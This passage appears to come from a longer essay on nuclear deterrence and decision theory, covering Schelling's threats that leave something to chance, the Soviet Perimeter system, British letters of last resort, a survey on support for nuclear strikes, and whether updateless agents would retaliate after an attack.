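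Both sides in a nuclear standoff can make commitments, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no weapons and makes no demands. As in a commitment race, each side may try to leave the other with the last chance to avoid disaster. Schelling, whom the post on his book quotes, also observed that a deterrent threat needs an implicit promise not to attack if the enemy complies. A country that looks too capable of destroying its rival by surprise may provoke the attack it fears. Schelling wrote that Leo Szilard had even suggested giving foreign spies immunity, since they might be the only people who could convincingly report that no surprise attack was coming.

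One reader of the post asked why the United States hadn't announced in 1945 that it would use nuclear weapons against any country that tried to develop them. Someone else asked what he would do if he learned two years later that Britain had a bomb program. He answered that he would first try secret diplomacy and then threaten to destroy one site a day, and that Britain should have foreseen this and never started. Others doubted that an ally would give in so easily, or that American voters would accept such a policy. His argument was valid if Britain reasoned as he expected, but otherwise he was committed to bombing London.

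A state is also not a single agent. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets aside the complication that whoever makes a nuclear threat is more like a group acting together than one person. This complication is important for timeless decision theory because there may be no single computation whose output the enemy could predict. The president who makes a threat may have left office before anyone tests it, and the order to retaliate has to pass through officers who may reason differently.

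Finally, retaliation kills people who had no part in the attack, whereas someone who keeps a costly promise to a driver bears the loss herself. Lewis pointed out that most of the people an American counterattack would kill had never chosen the Soviet government and obeyed it out of fear. He thought that the missile crews, if they really intended useless retaliation, were both benefactors of their country and "fiends in human shape". If we count these deaths in full and put the harm from retaliation at 100 instead of 50, the commitment is worth 3 instead of 3.5. A false alarm then causes a loss of 200, so the commitment stops being worthwhile once the chance of one reaches 1.5%.

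### Automatic retaliation, sealed letters and chance

Governments have looked for ways to make retaliation more likely, or less dependent on anyone's decision, rather than relying on being the sort of agent that retaliates. Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if precommitments guaranteed retaliation.

The most direct way to commit to retaliation is to build a machine that retaliates by itself. The Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", came close to this in the 1980s. Once leaders had activated it, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it couldn't, a few officers in a protected bunker could decide whether to launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, say that the Russians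 came closest to building an automatic retaliation system. Others think that writers exaggerate such systems. A letter to the editors of the magazine *Inference* describes two well-known critics of deterrence as confused about several subjects, including "so-called doomsday machines".

An automatic retaliation system is the nearest thing in nuclear strategy to a program an opponent could read. But the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, so it could not have deterred Americans who didn't know about it. A common explanation is that Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew retaliation was possible even after their deaths. If so, its main benefit was to lower the risk of a launch on a false alarm.

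*Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (Amadae, 2018) is much more critical of following a program. Amadae argues that game theory reduced rationality to following rules, which a machine can do without understanding them, and that this made it seem reasonable to prepare for, and intend to fight, a self-defeating war. The objection applies to any theory on which an agent should carry out its best policy without reconsidering what the act would achieve.

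Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister may be dead by the time a commander reads them. The letters stay sealed on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office.

This is an unusually clean test of the theories because the prime minister decides on a policy before any attack, but nobody reads the letter, so what she writes can't cause an enemy to hold back. A causal decision theorist who thinks retaliation would be pointless should therefore write "do not retaliate", even though she decides in advance. A timeless decision theorist should do the same unless foreign governments can predict what she writes from what they know about how she thinks. Both would want the enemy to believe the letter says the opposite.

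Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can't credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy her own country, but she can take steps that might lead to war without anyone choosing it. In Schelling's words, which Weiner quotes, the threatener may or may not carry out the threat, "and even I can't be altogether sure". Schelling compared this to two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can dance on the loose gravel until the other gives in.

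Even a small risk of war can be enough to make an enemy concede. If the enemy would lose 5 by conceding and 100 in a war, it should concede once standing firm carries more than a 5% chance of war. The leader who creates the risk also bears it, so the side that cares more about the outcome has the advantage. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's naval blockade made shooting more likely, and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, proved less willing to accept the danger.

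This method doesn't require predicting what a leader would finally decide. It even benefits from the uncertainty that would make Newcomb's predictor useless. Its drawback is that it creates a real risk from the beginning, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out.

### Whether leaders would retaliate

Pauly and McDermott think that Schelling left out the people who make the decisions. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, but Kennedy still had to choose how to respond. Unless a doomsday machine responds automatically, someone always has to make that choice. Pauly and McDermott argue that nuclear threats are credible anyway, because people under attack may act out of anger, fear, humiliation or a desire for revenge. Leaders differ in how well they control these feelings, and no leader can be sure what another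 is feeling.

One reply in *How can humans make precommitments?* similarly suggests that evolution gave us a lust for revenge because it makes our threats believable. Another proposes giving the launch keys to people who have been trained to retaliate automatically. Someone who retaliates out of vengefulness or training may act as a timeless agent would, but without calculating what the enemy predicted.

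No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack, so there is no direct evidence of what a leader would do after one. The best recent experiments are about a different choice. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war that Iran had started and the United States was expected to win. Respondents chose between continuing the war and ending it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city, which would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and 2 million in another.

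Support for the strike grew with the number of American soldiers it would save, but the larger strike had significant support even when only 100 soldiers were at risk. Respondents also favored a strike more when it would cut American deaths from 8,000 to none than when it would cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. People with punitive attitudes, such as those who favored the death penalty or agreed that some people deserve to suffer, were more likely to support using the bomb.

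The respondents were members of the public answering questions online, not leaders deciding whether to retaliate. Still, the results make it more believable that some leaders would retaliate without expecting to gain anything. They also suggest that the punitive attitudes that would make a leader's threat credible may make her more willing to use nuclear weapons first, or to trust a false alarm. A country that chose vengeful leaders might therefore deter its enemies better but still be less safe.

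### After deterrence has failed

Suppose the attack has happened and nobody doubts it. An agent that updates on this in the ordinary way compares a loss of 100 with a loss of 150 and doesn't retaliate. An agent that follows Dai's updateless approach, from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, still compares the two policies as they looked beforehand, when retaliating had an expected loss of 1.5 and not retaliating had an expected loss of 5. Provided that false alarms are rare enough, it retaliates, even though it knows that this will add a loss of 50 and prevent nothing.

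It is less clear what an agent following Yudkowsky's theory would do, because his 2009 version is updateless only about what depends on the agent's own output. If the remaining 1% chance of attack comes from an enemy that occasionally misreads the agent, the attack depends on the agent's output, and the agent retaliates as an updateless one would.

But some rivals may be impossible to deter. Suppose that, of every 100 possible rivals, one would attack no matter what the agent did, four would attack only if they foresaw no retaliation, and 95 would never attack. The chance of attack is still 1% with the commitment and 5% without it. The agent's output doesn't affect which kind of rival it faces, so the agent should take into account what an attack reveals about the kind of rival it is facing.

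- If the agent expects to retaliate, the four deterrable rivals would have held back, so it must be facing the one that nothing could deter. Retaliating would only add 50 to its losses, so it shouldn't retaliate.
- If it expects not to retaliate, there is an 80% chance that it is facing a rival it could have deterred. Supposing that it retaliates, it calculates an expected loss of 0.2 × 150 = 30, compared with 100 if it doesn't. So it should retaliate.

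Either conclusion undermines itself, much as the man fleeing Death wants to leave whichever city he chooses. An updateless agent avoids the problem because its decision doesn't depend on which kind of rival it has met. It retaliates even though it can infer that this enemy was never going to be deterred.

In the discussion of precommitments, one reader defends this kind of resolve and says that a transparent agent needs no further reason to carry out its threat. Another doubts that any reasonable values could favor retaliation that would end humanity. An updateless agent can largely agree with the second reader. If the loss from retaliation were 10,000, a hundred times the loss from the attack, the commitment would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of attack from 5% to below about 0.05%, even with no false alarms. But if the agent was confident that the commitment had cut the chance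 that far, and the attack came anyway, it would retaliate. By 1994, Gauthier would have refused to retaliate whatever the odds had been.
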